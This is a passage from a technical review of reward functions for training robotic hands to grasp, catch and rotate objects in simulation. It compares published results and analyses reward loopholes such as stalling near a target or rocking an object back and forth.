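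The same reward can give very different results depending on the training procedure. When Wan and colleagues trained a policy on all their objects at once, it succeeded on 30.5% of the training objects. When they started with one object and added the rest in stages, it reached 82.7%. Their complete method also trained specialist policies for groups of similar objects and merged them. The final policy, which observed only camera data and the hand's own joints, succeeded on 85.4% of training objects and 78.2% of test objects. The original UniDexGrasp reached 73.7% and 66.9% with the same reward, so the improvement came from the training procedure.

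### Aiming at a proposed pose

In the version of UniDexGrasp that aims at a pose, a separate network first proposes a grasp for the object. The proposal gives the hand's position, its orientation and the angle of every joint. The reward then includes a penalty for being away from that pose:

r_goal = −w₁·Σ|qⱼ − qⱼ*| − w₂·‖t − t*‖ − w₃·θ

Here qⱼ is the angle of joint j, t is the hand's position relative to the object, and the starred values come from the proposal. The angle θ is how far the hand would have to turn to match the proposed orientation. The three weights set how heavily each kind of error is penalized. An extra gate applies the lift term only when the hand is close to the proposed pose.

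This reward leaves less for the policy to discover, but it needs good grasp proposals. Xu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidate grasps for each of 5,519 objects. They kept 1.12 million, about one in five, in which the hand held the object against gravity from six directions and overlapped it by no more than 1 mm.

The paper also tested the policy with inaccurate proposals. On object categories it had not trained on, the policy succeeded 58% of the time with the network's own proposals. Success was 57% when the proposed poses were shifted so that the hand would overlap the object by half a centimetre, but fell to 39% when the overlap was about 1 cm. It fell to 35% when the proposed hand stopped 3 mm short of the object. The paper describes the policy as robust to such errors, but these results support that only for small overlaps.

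Leaving the grasp free gave slightly higher success rates. All the policies in the table had access to the simulator's full state and used UniDexGrasp's method of adding objects in stages.

| Objects | Aiming at a proposed pose | Free grasp, as Wan and colleagues report it |
|---|---|---|
| Training objects | 74% | 79.4% |
| New objects, familiar categories | 71% | 74.3% |
| New categories | 66% | 70.8% |

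The gaps are no larger than the spread of 5 to 7 points between Xu and colleagues' own training runs, so aiming at a pose may cost nothing at all. It also lets a person choose the grasp. Xu and colleagues used a model that matches images to text to pick the proposal that best fitted an instruction, such as holding a hammer by its handle. After ten minutes of fine-tuning, it was right about 90% of the time for bottles and hammers. If any secure hold will do, the free reward is simpler, since it needs no set of grasps to aim at. (Human demonstrations are another source of target poses, and a later section covers them.)

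### From the object's centre to its surface

The bias that Mosbach and Behnke found when measuring to an object's centre also affects the 2023 reward. Suppose a box 10 cm wide and 4 cm thick lies on a table. Five fingertips bunched on top of it are about 2 cm from its centre, and fingertips against its sides are 5 cm away. The fingertip term above gives −0.05 for pressing on top and −0.125 for surrounding the box. Measuring to the surface removes this bias because all the distances become zero, but the term still doesn't favour surrounding the box.

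*UniGraspTransformer* (2024), a successor to the two UniDexGrasp papers, measures distances from 36 points on the hand to a point cloud of the object's surface. It trains a separate policy for each object and then combines them into one network. The single-object policies averaged a 94.1% success rate across 3,200 training objects, a figure that isn't comparable with the test results above.

Its reward also keeps the hand open during the approach. Before contact, it subtracts 0.1 times the distance between the hand's current joint angles and those of a fixed open pose. If 18 finger joints are each half a radian from the open pose, the penalty is about 0.21 per step. This discourages the hand from closing early and knocking the object away. After contact, the penalty stops and the lift reward begins.

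*UniGraspTransformer* counts the hand as in "contact" with the object when the average distance from the 36 points to the object falls below 0.06, or 6 cm if the unit is metres. An open hand just above a small object could meet this condition, so the hand may start to close and rise before it touches anything. The condition is therefore better suited to timing the grasp than to confirming it.

### Fingertip distance against contact rewards

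Shukla, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Catch It All!*, compared these kinds of reward directly. They trained a humanoid robot's arm and its 20-joint hand to catch thrown objects, both underhand and overhand. Their main grasp term is

exp(−10·(d_max − R)),

where d_max is the distance in metres from the object's centre to the farthest fingertip, and R is an estimate of the object's radius. Subtracting R gives an approximate distance to the surface, which is much faster to compute than the exact one. The approximation is poor for flat objects. With R set to 8 cm, fingertips 2 cm from the centre would earn 1.8, while touching a ball earns 1. Shukla and colleagues trained only on simple shapes, where the error should be smaller.

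The reward term uses the distance from the object to the farthest fingertip. If four fingertips touch a ball and the fifth is 5 cm from its surface, the term gives 0.61. If it used the average distance, 1 cm, it would give 0.90, and bringing in the last finger would add less reward.

Shukla and colleagues replaced this term with several alternatives. The contact reward gives 0.1 when one finger touches the object, 0.3 for two and 0.7 for three or more, plus 0.3 if the palm touches it along with at least two fingers. The stability reward, taken from earlier work on catching, grows with the time the object has spent in the hand. Every version also rewarded closeness between palm and object, and the palm-only version doubled the weight of that reward. They tested each policy in Isaac Gym, the simulator used for training, and then in MuJoCo, which computes contacts differently. The table gives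 success rates in percent.

| Grasp reward | Isaac Gym, underhand | Isaac Gym, overhand | MuJoCo, underhand | MuJoCo, overhand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest fingertip to surface | 79.5 | 60.0 | 81.6 | 22.1 |
| Palm distance only | 73.8 | 58.5 | 16.2 | 8.2 |
| Stability | 17.1 | 31.2 | 18.0 | 10.2 |
| Contact | 9.0 | 22.9 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Fingertip distance and contact, half weight each | 33.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 |

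Adding the fingertip term to palm distance improved results only slightly in Isaac Gym, but in MuJoCo it raised underhand success from 16.2% to 81.6%. This may be because a hand trained only to bring its palm to the object learned catches that depended on the details of one simulator's physics.

The contact reward did badly even in the simulator it was trained in. It gives no guidance until a finger touches the object, and a thrown object may bounce away right after that. Combining it with the fingertip term was also much worse than using the fingertip term alone. The contact term is a more likely cause of this drop than the combined version's halved fingertip weight, since the palm-only version had no fingertip term and still caught 73.8% of underhand throws. Perhaps the contact term hurts because it also rewards touches that knock the object away.

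The paper's narrow margins of error are about the size that chance in the test throws alone would produce. They don't show how much results would vary between training runs with the same reward. The results may also be specific to catching, where the hand has a fraction of a second to close. Contact rewards may do better with an object on a table, which stays near the hand after a clumsy touch.

On the real robot, Shukla and colleagues tested a policy that located the object with a single camera, using nine objects it had never trained on, including plush toys, a bag of chips and a rigid bowl. It caught 14 of 36 underhand throws (38.9%) and 13 of 36 overhand throws (36.1%). A skilled operator controlling a robot remotely caught 3 of 44 throws. The real tests used only the fingertip reward, so the comparison between rewards comes only from simulation.

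### Keeping fingers free for a second task

Most grasp rewards encourage a hand to use every finger, which leaves none for anything else. *HANDFUL* trains a four-fingered LEAP Hand to grasp a small block and then push, press, twist, pull or pick up something else without letting go. For each grasp, the designer selects one or two fingers as active and the rest as inactive. The reward is the sum of these terms:

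| Term | Formula | Largest effect per step |
|---|---|---|
| Palm near the block | 2·(1 − tanh(5d)) | 2 |
| Active parts within 5 cm of the block | 2.5 × fraction of active parts | 2.5 |
| Active parts close to the block | 7.5 × average of exp(−20dᵢ) | 7.5 |
| Block near its goal in the air | 40·(1 − tanh(5D)) | 40 |
| Inactive fingers pressing on the block | −(total force) | −1.5 |
| Hand pressing on the table | −0.05 × force | −1 |
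| Arm joint speed | −1.5 × speed | no limit |

The palm counts as an active part, so a "one-finger" grasp can hold the block between that finger and the palm. The penalty for using an inactive finger is small compared with the rest of the reward. Raising the block from 20 cm below its goal to the goal increases the fourth term from 9.5 to 40, while the inactive fingers can reduce the reward by at most 1.5. The penalty should stop a finger from resting on the block needlessly, but a policy that needed a third finger to lift the block would still use it.

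This produced nine workable grasps, with an average success rate of 94.7%. HANDFUL then trained second-task policies from these grasps, dropped the weaker ones in two rounds and kept the best for each task. The table compares its average success rate (%) over five runs with those of two alternatives. An attempt counted only if the block stayed in the hand.

| Second task | HANDFUL | All fingers active | One policy, reward switches partway |
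|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 69.9 | 66.7 | 32.4 |
| Press a button | 77.8 | 44.3 | 10.1 |
| Twist a knob | 61.5 | 49.4 | 0 |
| Pull a drawer | 78.9 | 59.0 | 0 |
| Pick up a second object | 76.5 | 0 | 0 |

Reserving fingers mattered most when the hand had to pick up a second object, and hardly at all for pushing. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because a hand with every finger active also has no choice of which fingers to grasp with. In the last column, a single policy was trained on both tasks, with a reward that changed at a fixed time step. It often attempted the second task without learning a stable grasp. This stage skipping is possible because the second reward begins whether or not the hand is holding the block.

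The reward for the second task still lets a hand earn most of the points after dropping the block. In the pushing task, a perfect performance earns 38.5 points per step, of which 7.5 are for keeping the grasping fingers on the block. A block lying on the table reduces the reward by slightly more than 4 points. A hand that drops the block and then pushes perfectly can therefore earn close to 27 points per step, or 70% of the maximum. Only the success condition requires the hand to both keep hold of the block and complete the push.

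On a real hand, HANDFUL completed both parts in 34 of 75 trials. The success rate was 66.7% for pushing, 53.3% for the button, 40% each for the knob and drawer, and 26.7% for the second object. In 27 of the 41 failures, the robot did the second task but dropped the block. It was replaying successful movements from simulation, chosen by the block's starting position, so it couldn't react when the block began to slip. The dropped blocks are therefore evidence of differences between simulation and reality, and don't show that the policy had learned to let go of the block to finish the second task.

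### Penalties for overlap, drift and dropping

Simulated bodies can overlap slightly when they press together, and a hand with many fingers can use this to get a hold that no real hand could have. The grasping reward in DexRepNet++ therefore includes a penalty for penetration:

r = approach + lift + penetration + target

The approach term is 0.1·(1/(10d + 0.25) − 1), where d is the sum of the distances from the fingertips to the object's surface. It reaches 0.3 when every fingertip touches. The lift term is 1 once the object is more than 2 cm above the table. The target term is 10 when the object is within 10 cm of the target and 20 when it is within 5 cm.

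The penetration term is 0.01·(1 − eˣ), with a minimum of −100, where x is the combined depth by which the hand overlaps the object and the table. The penalty is 0.02 at a depth of 1, 0.5 at 4 and 30 at 8. The target reward also switches off at a depth of about 8, so the hand can't collect it with its fingers deep inside the object. The paper doesn't give the unit of depth. It can't be metres, since the penalty for 1 cm of overlap would be only 0.0001. If it is millimetres, the penalty would be small for the slight overlap of a normal grip and severe for a deep overlap.

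Liu and colleagues trained on 40 objects, starting from a policy that imitated human grasps, and reached 88.1% success on 5,355 unseen objects. In a separate experiment that followed UniDexGrasp's procedure but used a different reward, their policy reached 96.4% on unseen objects. Because this policy was given complete object shapes, its closer match is the version of UniDexGrasp++ with full access to the simulator's state, which reached 83.7%. The paper instead compares it with the version that used camera data, which reached 78.2%. The gap of about 13 points between the policy and the full-access version is probably due to what the policy observes, which is the paper's subject, and not to its reward terms. On a real four-fingered Allegro Hand, success was up to 85% with several cameras and just over 75% with a partial view of the object.

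Drift and dropping appear in the reward used by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*. An evolutionary algorithm designs the robot's body, which can have up to five jointed appendages of almost any shape, and PPO then trains a policy for each body. Because the reward can't refer to a thumb or a palm, it refers to appendage tips and to the root, the central part from which they grow. The robot hangs above a table and has to lift an object up to its root. The main terms are:

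| Term | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Tips near the object, before first contact | up to 0.4 |
| Average contact force of the tips, counting at most 1 N each | up to 0.8 |
| At least two appendages touch the object | 0.8 |
| Lift, rising from 2.2 cm to 3 cm above the start | up to 8 |
| Object near the root | up to 2 |
| Object off the table, nearly still, with at least two contacts | 2 |
| Sideways drift beyond 4 cm | −0.05 per extra cm |
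| Object's linear speed | −0.25 per m/s |
| Dropping the object | −10 |

A perfect hold earns 13.6 points per step, while gripping the object on the table earns between 1.6 and 3.6. The late start of the lift term also makes tipping the object less rewarding. Balancing a cube on an edge raises its centre by 2.2 cm only if the cube is more than 10 cm wide.

The drop penalty is smaller than the reward for one step of perfect holding. Ending the episode after a drop matters more, because the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned. Similarly, moving the object 6 cm to the side reduces the reward by only 0.1 points per step, but the episode ends if the object moves out from under the root. A much larger drop penalty could make a robot that is still learning to grip avoid lifting altogether.

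In simulation, the best design picked up and held objects 99% of the time. Guo and colleagues then built it and gave it a policy that senses only its own joints. They lowered it over 24 unseen objects, ten times each, let it close and raised it again. It picked up the object in 80% of attempts. The only object it never picked up was the heaviest, a 687 g salt container. It was less reliable with round objects, picking up a ball and an avocado in five of ten attempts each. Guo and colleagues report no tests of the reward with individual terms removed.

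### Holds that satisfy the formula

A hand with several fingers can satisfy distance and contact reward terms in ways that two parallel fingers can't. These papers don't report how often their policies exploited such loopholes, but the reward formulas allow them.

A hand can stall by pressing on an object without enclosing it, since five fingertips resting on the lid of a box earn the full approach and contact rewards. Adding a term for the palm's distance doesn't help much, because the palm is also close. Requiring contact on opposing sides works better, as in the gate described earlier, which requires the thumb and at least one other finger. For a hand without a thumb, the code could check that at least two contact forces point in roughly opposite directions.

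Trapping the object against the table is a more forceful version of the same mistake. Pushing down makes every contact firmer, so a reward proportional to force would encourage it. Guo and colleagues count at most 1 N of force per fingertip and reward a stable grasp only once the object is off the table. HANDFUL penalises only the hand's own contact with the table, and only while it learns the first grasp, so the penalty doesn't apply when the hand presses the block into the table. A designer could fix this by penalising any force between object and table that exceeds the object's weight.

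Holding an object with the back of a finger is harder to exclude, because the object does rise. A hand can clamp a pen between the back of one finger and the pad of the next. The fingertips are close to the pen, two fingers touch it and it reaches its target, so the hand earns nearly all of the rewards described above. HANDFUL's check that the object is in the grasp would also accept this hold, because it requires only that the block is off the table and the chosen fingers are within 7 cm of its centre, regardless of which side of the finger touches it.

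A reward for reaching a proposed pose rules out such a hold unless the proposals include it, because the joint angles would be wrong. The open-hand term in UniGraspTransformer discourages the curled approach that leads to such a hold, but has no effect after contact. A direct test would compare the direction of each contact force with the direction the finger pad faces, as the Panda gripper's grasp check does for two fingers.

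Whether the designer should forbid the hold depends on how secure it is. Guo and colleagues' robots have no finger pads, so the researchers can't require a grasp to use them. Instead, they test the grasp by pulling on the object for 60 seconds, changing the direction at random and increasing the force every 3 seconds. The longer the object stays in place, the higher the design scores, whichever surfaces hold it.

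## Rewards for turning an object in the hand

A hand that has picked up a screwdriver may still have to turn it round before using it. The fingers do this by taking turns to let go and find new holds while the others keep it from falling. A reward that only favours a firm grip would discourage letting go.

The task has two common versions. *In-hand reorientation* requires the hand to turn the object to a target orientation, and an attempt succeeds when the remaining angle is below a tolerance. *Continuous rotation* requires the hand to keep turning the object about a fixed axis, and researchers measure how far the object turns and how long it stays in the hand.

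### The angle between two orientations

Simulators usually store an orientation as a unit *quaternion*, a set of four numbers (w, x, y, z). For a turn by an angle θ about some axis, w is cos(θ/2), and (x, y, z) is a vector along the axis with length sin(θ/2). To find the turn that separates an object from its target, the code multiplies the object's quaternion by the target's, with the signs of the target's x, y and z reversed. If v is the (x, y, z) part of the result, the angle is

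θ = 2·arcsin(min(1, ‖v‖)).

Suppose a cube has turned 30° about the vertical axis and its target is at 90°. The quaternions are (0.966, 0, 0, 0.259) and (0.707, 0, 0, 0.707), and the product is (0.866, 0, 0, −0.5). The length of v is 0.5, so θ is 60°, or 1.05 radians. The minimum caps the length at 1, because rounding errors can push it slightly higher, where the arcsine is undefined.

*Isaac Gym* (2021), the paper on NVIDIA's simulator, gives an incorrect equation for the Shadow Hand. The equation has "max" in place of "min" and takes the length of the whole quaternion, which is always 1, so it puts every orientation 180° from the target. The code printed in the paper is the better version to copy.

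### Paying for progress or for closeness

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a simulated Shadow Hand at OpenAI to turn a block and then ran the policy on a real hand. The reward at each step is the reduction in angle,

r = θ_t − θ_{t+1},

plus 5 when the angle falls below 0.4 radians (23°), and minus 20 if the hand drops the block. After each success the hand gets a new target. This is undiscounted potential-based shaping with −θ as the potential, plus a bonus and a penalty.

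NVIDIA's reward for the same hand pays for closeness at every step:

r = 1/(θ + 0.1) − 10d − 0.0002·Σa²

Here d is the distance in metres from the object to its target position, and the last term penalises large actions a. Reaching the target orientation adds 250 to the reward and triggers a new target. The code includes a penalty for dropping the object, but it is set to 0. *Isaac Gym* uses the same reward for the Allegro Hand. The table compares only the angle terms.

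| Remaining angle | OpenAI, for waiting one step | NVIDIA, for waiting one step | OpenAI, for turning 0.1 rad closer | NVIDIA, rise in reward per step after turning 0.1 rad closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 rad (180°) | 0 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1.57 rad (90°) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 rad (23°) | 0 | 2.00 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 rad (11°) | 0 | 3.33 | 0.1 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 rad (6°) | 0 | 5.00 | 0.1 | 5.00 |

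Under NVIDIA's reward with a tolerance of 0.1 radians, a hand that stops turning the object just outside the tolerance gets almost 5 points per step. If it reaches the target, it gets 250 points and a new target, which is probably far away and so gives little reward at first. Suppose each new target is a quarter turn away and the hand turns the object at a constant speed. The closeness term then averages about 1.4 points per step during the turn, so reaching the target earns more than stalling only if the hand needs fewer than about 70 steps per target.

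NVIDIA's bonus was large enough for its simulated hand to learn to reach 20 targets in a row, with a tolerance of 0.1 radians, after just under an hour of training on one graphics processor. A smaller bonus could easily make waiting near a target more rewarding than reaching it. MotrixLab's *Shadow Hand Cube Repose* lists a bonus of 2 with the same tolerance. If that were combined with NVIDIA's closeness term and a new target after each success, the bonus would be less than half the reward for one step of waiting near the target.

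OpenAI's reward avoids this problem because waiting earns nothing. In simulation, the policy reached a median of 50 targets in a row with the block, the maximum counted. On the real hand, the median was 13, or 28.5 with the wrist joint locked. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained policies without varying the simulated physics, which reached a median of only 2 targets. They did not compare rewards, so although the results show that this reward can work, they don't show whether it works better than others.

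*Dextrous Tactile In-Hand Manipulation Using a Modular Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2023) uses both forms in one training run. Training starts with a closeness reward, 1/(θ + ε), plus bonuses for success and penalties for drops. It later switches to a reward for changes in angle and position, capped at each step. The return is then easier to interpret because it is a sum of physical quantities. The cap also keeps the policy from optimizing for very high rewards under a few favourable simulated conditions instead of learning to handle all of them.

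*Learning a Shape-Conditioned Agent for Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation of Various Objects* (2024) uses a progress reward with a cap of 0.1 radians per step:

r = min(θ_{t−1} − θ_t, 0.1) − 8·(change in distance from the starting position) − (1/6)·Σ(q − q₀)⁴

The last term keeps each finger joint angle q near its starting value q₀. Its fourth power penalises large movements heavily but hardly affects small ones. The cap makes the hand turn the object slowly, which helps when the policy moves from simulation to a real robot. It limits only gains, so the reward still subtracts the full angle when the object turns back quickly.

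### Rewards for rotation speed

Continuous rotation may have no target orientation to measure against, so a natural reward is the object's rotation speed about the chosen axis. Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation*, used this reward to train an Allegro Hand to turn objects on its fingertips. They limited the reward to between −0.5 and 0.5, with speed in radians per second. They explain that without this limit, the policy learns to rotate the object as fast as possible without keeping it stable.

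The limit removes the reward for extra speed but doesn't penalise it. The real hand turned a set of heavy objects by an average of 24 radians in trials of up to 30 seconds, or about 0.8 radians per second.

Where the designer puts the limit also affects *rocking*, in which the hand turns the object back and forth without making overall progress. Suppose the hand turns an object forward at 0.5 radians per second for nine steps, then snaps it back to the start in one step at 4.5 radians per second. The table gives the total reward over one second (20 steps).

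| Motion during one second | No limit | Limited to ±0.5 | Only forward speed limited, to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady turning at 0.5 rad/s | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rocking, with no net rotation | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Spinning freely at 20 rad/s for 0.3 s, then falling | 120 | 3 | 3 |

When the reward caps rotation speed in both directions, rocking the object back and forth earns 80% as much as real rotation, because the fast return counts as only −0.5. Capping only the forward speed removes this loophole. Qi and colleagues don't report rocking, and their penalties on torque and energy would lower the reward for a sharp return. They also measured net rotation on the real hand, which rocking would not increase.

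Rocking did appear in *Rotating without Seeing*, in which Yin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained an Allegro Hand to rotate objects in its palm using only touch sensors. When they used the simulator's angular velocity as the reward, the hand often learned undesirable motions such as "vibrating around a specific pose", which they attribute to noisy velocity readings. Readings taken at single moments can also miss the motion between them, so an object can be moving forward at every reading and still make no progress.

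Yin and colleagues replaced the velocity with the angle the object had actually turned since the last step, and the hand then rotated objects consistently across training runs. They limited this angle in both directions, so the asymmetry in the table remains, and a slow turn forward followed by a fast return could in principle still earn reward.

An object can also rotate by rolling. A ball with a radius of 3 cm turns by 2 radians when it rolls 6 cm across the palm. If the reward is for rotation about a horizontal axis, this earns as much as controlled turning by the fingers. The ball must then roll back or it will fall off the hand, so designers penalise sideways motion or distance from the starting position, and often end the episode when the object has moved too far.

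Qi and colleagues' penalty is 0.3 times the square of the object's speed, so it discourages throwing much more than slow rolling. If speed is in metres per second, an object moving at 1 m/s loses 0.3 points per step, which is more than half the maximum rotation reward, while a ball rolling at 2 cm/s loses about 0.0001. (The paper's appendix puts a minus sign on both the penalty and its weight, which taken literally would reward the motion.) A penalty on distance, such as NVIDIA's 10 points per metre, grows as the ball rolls away, even slowly, and reaches 0.6 points per step at 6 cm.

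*Tossing* is the most extreme exploit, because an object in the air keeps spinning without any help from the hand. In the table, 0.3 seconds of fast spinning earns as much as 12 seconds of steady turning when the reward has no speed limit. The limit reduces the toss's reward to 3 points, and the toss also loses the rest of the episode.

In *Learning Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation with a Torque-Controlled Hand* (2022), a milder version of tossing was a common failure. The hand turned a cube by about 90° and then opened its fingers, so that the cube turned slightly further and immediately fell. A reward for angle encourages this whenever the extra rotation adds more reward than the drop takes away. The hand also commonly twisted its fingers so far that it got stuck. A penalty on the joints that move the fingers sideways fixed this.

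### What a drop should cost

A penalty for dropping the object discourages careless turning, but it can also train a policy not to turn the object at all. For a quarter turn, OpenAI's reward gives 1.17 points for progress down to the 0.4-radian tolerance and 5 for success, or 6.17 in total. It subtracts 20 for a drop, while keeping the block still on the palm scores zero.

If a completed turn earns a reward G, a drop brings a penalty D, and every attempt ends in one or the other, then trying is better than keeping still only when the chance of success is above D/(G + D). This ignores any reward for progress before a drop. The same threshold applies to a series of targets if the chance of success is the same for each.

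| Drop penalty | Turning pays if it succeeds more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 100 | 94% |

Early in training, a policy that drops the block in half its attempts would therefore get a higher reward from OpenAI's function by keeping the hand still. If it learns to do that, it gets less practice at turning the block. Andrychowicz and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and their hand did learn to turn the block. The calculation still shows a risk, which grows if a designer raises the drop penalty to make the hand more careful.

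Ending the episode when the object drops is a milder deterrent than a drop penalty early in training, because the policy has little future reward to lose. The loss grows as the policy improves, which may be why NVIDIA's hand could learn with a drop penalty of 0.

As with the plain distance reward −d, ending an episode early works badly if the reward at each step is negative. Under NVIDIA's reward, the hand earns 0.31 − 0.5 = −0.19 per step when the object is half a turn from its target orientation and 5 cm from its target position. Letting the object fall would stop this loss, although the distance penalty would grow until the object was 24 cm away and counted as dropped.

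Another option is to penalise inaction. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) reprints a version of NVIDIA's code that applies half the drop penalty if time runs out before the hand reaches its target. With OpenAI's figures, a hand that kept still would lose 10 points, and turning the object would become worthwhile at a 38% chance of success instead of 76%.

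The size of a penalty also depends on how the code scales it. *Aero Hand Open* (2026), which presents a tendon-driven hand, gives a fall of the cube a weight of −100 and ends the episode. But it multiplies the whole reward by the length of a step, 0.05 seconds, so a fall subtracts only 5 points. The rotation term is the cube's rotation speed, with no upper limit, and adds 1 point per radian after the same scaling. A fall therefore cancels the reward for 5 radians of turning, about four-fifths of a full turn. A hand that usually drops the cube before turning it that far would score higher by keeping still.

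*Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (2026) instead restricts the policy to movements designed to keep the object in the grasp, while a controller balances the forces from the fingers. The drop penalty is 0. The fingers keep their existing hold, which limits how far they can turn the object.

### Moving targets and rotation by touch

A designer can turn continuous rotation into small reorientations by moving the target ahead each time the object reaches it. *AnyRotate* (2024), a system for rotating objects by touch with the hand in any orientation, does this with keypoints on the object. It also rewards the change in angle about the chosen axis, up to 0.025 radians per step, and applies a penalty and ends the episode if the object's rotation axis tilts too far. At 20 steps per second, this cap would equal the 0.5 radians per second that Qi and colleagues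 used.

Guo and colleagues evolve robot bodies and train the robots with moving targets. The target advances by 22.5° each time the object comes within 0.2 radians of it. The reward keeps NVIDIA's closeness term and bonus of 250, and adds a penalty of 10 for dropping the object. Moving the target in small increments greatly reduces the incentive to stall. Waiting just outside the tolerance earns 3.3 points per step, but it would be the better choice only if each 22.5° turn took more than about 200 steps, or 7 seconds.

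The reward also gives 1 point per step for a rotation speed between 0.25 and 1.5 radians per second. This is too small to keep the robot within that range. At 1.5 radians per second, the robot reaches a target about every 8 steps and earns roughly 32 points per step from bonuses. Doubling the speed would double those bonus points and lose only the 1 point. The best robot reached 3.66 radians per second in simulation, far above the range. The physical version averaged 1.39 radians per second on 15 objects it had not trained on. The researchers scored designs by net rotation over 30 seconds, so rocking an object back and forth could not improve a design's score.

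*Text2Touch* (2025) uses language models to write rewards for rotating an object by touch. Reward code printed in the paper combines many of the terms above: a capped change in angle, keypoint distances, and penalties for sideways speed, tilting and excessive rotation speed. The penalties apply only once the object rotates enough. A policy that is still learning to turn the object is therefore penalized less for careless turning, which should reduce the risk that it learns to keep still.

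Pens are harder because they are long and thin, and turning one about its long axis barely changes how it looks or how the hand can hold it. The code reprinted in *Going Beyond Heuristics* has a setting called ignore_z_rot, evidently for objects whose rotation about one axis doesn't matter. Without it, the angle formula can penalize a hand for a difference that nobody can see. Turning a pen to a target pose was one of the simulated Shadow Hand tasks in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, whose sparse-reward results a later section covers. A 2021 method by Charlesworth and Montana improved on the early success rates by planning movements in advance, but only in simulation.

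### Paying for a secure grasp

A hand can turn an object to the target angle with a grip that is about to fail. The angle reward is the same whether four fingers surround the object or two barely hold it, and the weak grip becomes apparent only when the hand tries to turn the object further. Some recent rewards therefore include a score for the grasp.

*Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score from the positions of the contacts, using a matrix G that converts the contact forces into the total force and torque on the object. The score is the smallest eigenvalue of GGᵀ, which measures how well the contacts can resist a push or twist in the direction where they are weakest. If all the contacts lie on one line, the score is zero, because they can't resist a twist about that line.

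For four contacts evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 3 cm, the eigenvalues are 4 for each direction of force, 0.0036 for twisting about the circle's axis and 0.0018 for tilting. The score is the smallest of these, 0.0018, and moving the contacts out to 4 cm raises it to 0.0032. With distances in metres, the torque values are so much smaller than the force values that the score mainly rewards spreading the contacts out. The score doesn't account for friction or the direction in which each finger presses, so a high score doesn't guarantee a firm hold.

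They tested the reward on a real Allegro Hand that could sense only its own joints. The hand had to rotate a cylinder, a cuboid and a ball with the palm at four different angles. For each kind of fingertip, they trained policies with and without the grasp score.

| Fingertips | Grasp score in the reward | Success rate | Average time held, up to 35 s | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 24% | 16.6 s | 0.78 |
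| Standard | Yes | 56% | 22.7 s | 1.25 |
| Cylindrical | No | 64% | 26.1 s | 1.06 |
| Cylindrical | Yes | 83% | 31.1 s | 1.27 |

With the grasp score, the objects turned further as well as staying in the hand longer, so the score didn't make the hand keep still. Changing the fingertips helped at least as much, since cylindrical fingertips without the score had a higher success rate than standard ones with it. The researchers trained each version three times, so a lucky training run is a less likely explanation for differences this large.

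### Reaching a position and an orientation together

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses*, combine a grasp reward with a harder version of reorientation. Their hand has to move an object to a target position as well as a target orientation, both relative to the palm, using only its fingers. The object must stay within 10 mm and 10° of the target for 20 steps, or one second. The hand then gets a new target without a reset. The reward has these terms:

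| Term | Formula or amount | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness in orientation | exp(−θ/30°)/6 | 0.17 per step |
| Closeness in position | α·exp(−d/σ)/4 | 0.25 per step |
| Within both tolerances | 0.5 | 0.5 per step |
| Target held for 20 steps | 45 | once per target |
| Grasp as secure as at the start | 0.05 × grasp score | 0.05 per step |
| Dropping the object | −80 | once, and the episode ends |
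| Joint torque and power | −0.10 × torque² − 0.15 × power² | no fixed limit |

The position term changes as the object turns. When θ is above 45°, α is 0.15 and σ is 30 mm, so an error of 20 mm lowers the reward by 0.02 per step. Once θ is 25° or less, α is 1 and σ is 15 mm, and the same error lowers it by 0.18. The hand can therefore shift the object while changing its grip and position it precisely later.

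Under this reward, a hand could stall by letting the object drift out of tolerance just before the 20th step, bringing it back and repeating this, which would earn about 0.7 points per step. By a rough estimate, stalling earns more than finishing if each new target takes more than 4 or 5 seconds. The policy doesn't observe how many steps it has held the target, which would make such timing hard to learn, and Lin and colleagues don't report any stalling.

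The drop penalty of 80 is large compared with the bonus of 45, so early in training a policy could easily learn to hold the object still. The training schedule starts with targets at most 5° and 10 mm away, which is within or at the tolerances, so holding still is often enough to succeed at first. As the success rate rises, the schedule moves the targets further away, up to 180° and 30 mm.

The grasp score measures how well the contacts can push along three axes and twist about three axes. For each axis, the code scores both directions and keeps the lower value. It then combines the six values with an average that depends mostly on the lowest. Unlike Chen and colleagues' score, this one accounts for friction and scales torque by the object's size so that force and torque are comparable. Beyond a certain force, squeezing harder no longer raises the score.

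The reward compares this quality, Q, with its value Q* at the start of the episode:

grasp score = 1 − (shortfall)², where the shortfall is (Q* − Q)/Q*, limited to between 0 and 1.

A grasp that keeps its initial quality scores 1, one that loses half scores 0.75, and one that loses all of it scores 0. Improving on the initial grasp earns nothing extra. Keeping the initial quality for a full episode of 400 steps earns 20 points, less than half the bonus for reaching one target. A hand that can reach its targets therefore earns more by moving than by staying still to protect its grasp.

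Lin and colleagues tested three parts of their method separately. The baselines differ because each row comes from its own experiment.

| Part tested | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied starting grasps | First target reached from unfamiliar grasps | 40.1% | 51.5% |
| Varied starting grasps | First target reached after the object fell onto the palm | 33.8% | 72.9% |
| Gradually harder targets | First target reached, full range of targets | 6.2% | 59.5% |
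| Grasp reward, in simulation | Episodes with at least one target reached | 53.7% | 59.1% |
| Grasp reward, on a real hand | Three targets reached in a row | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

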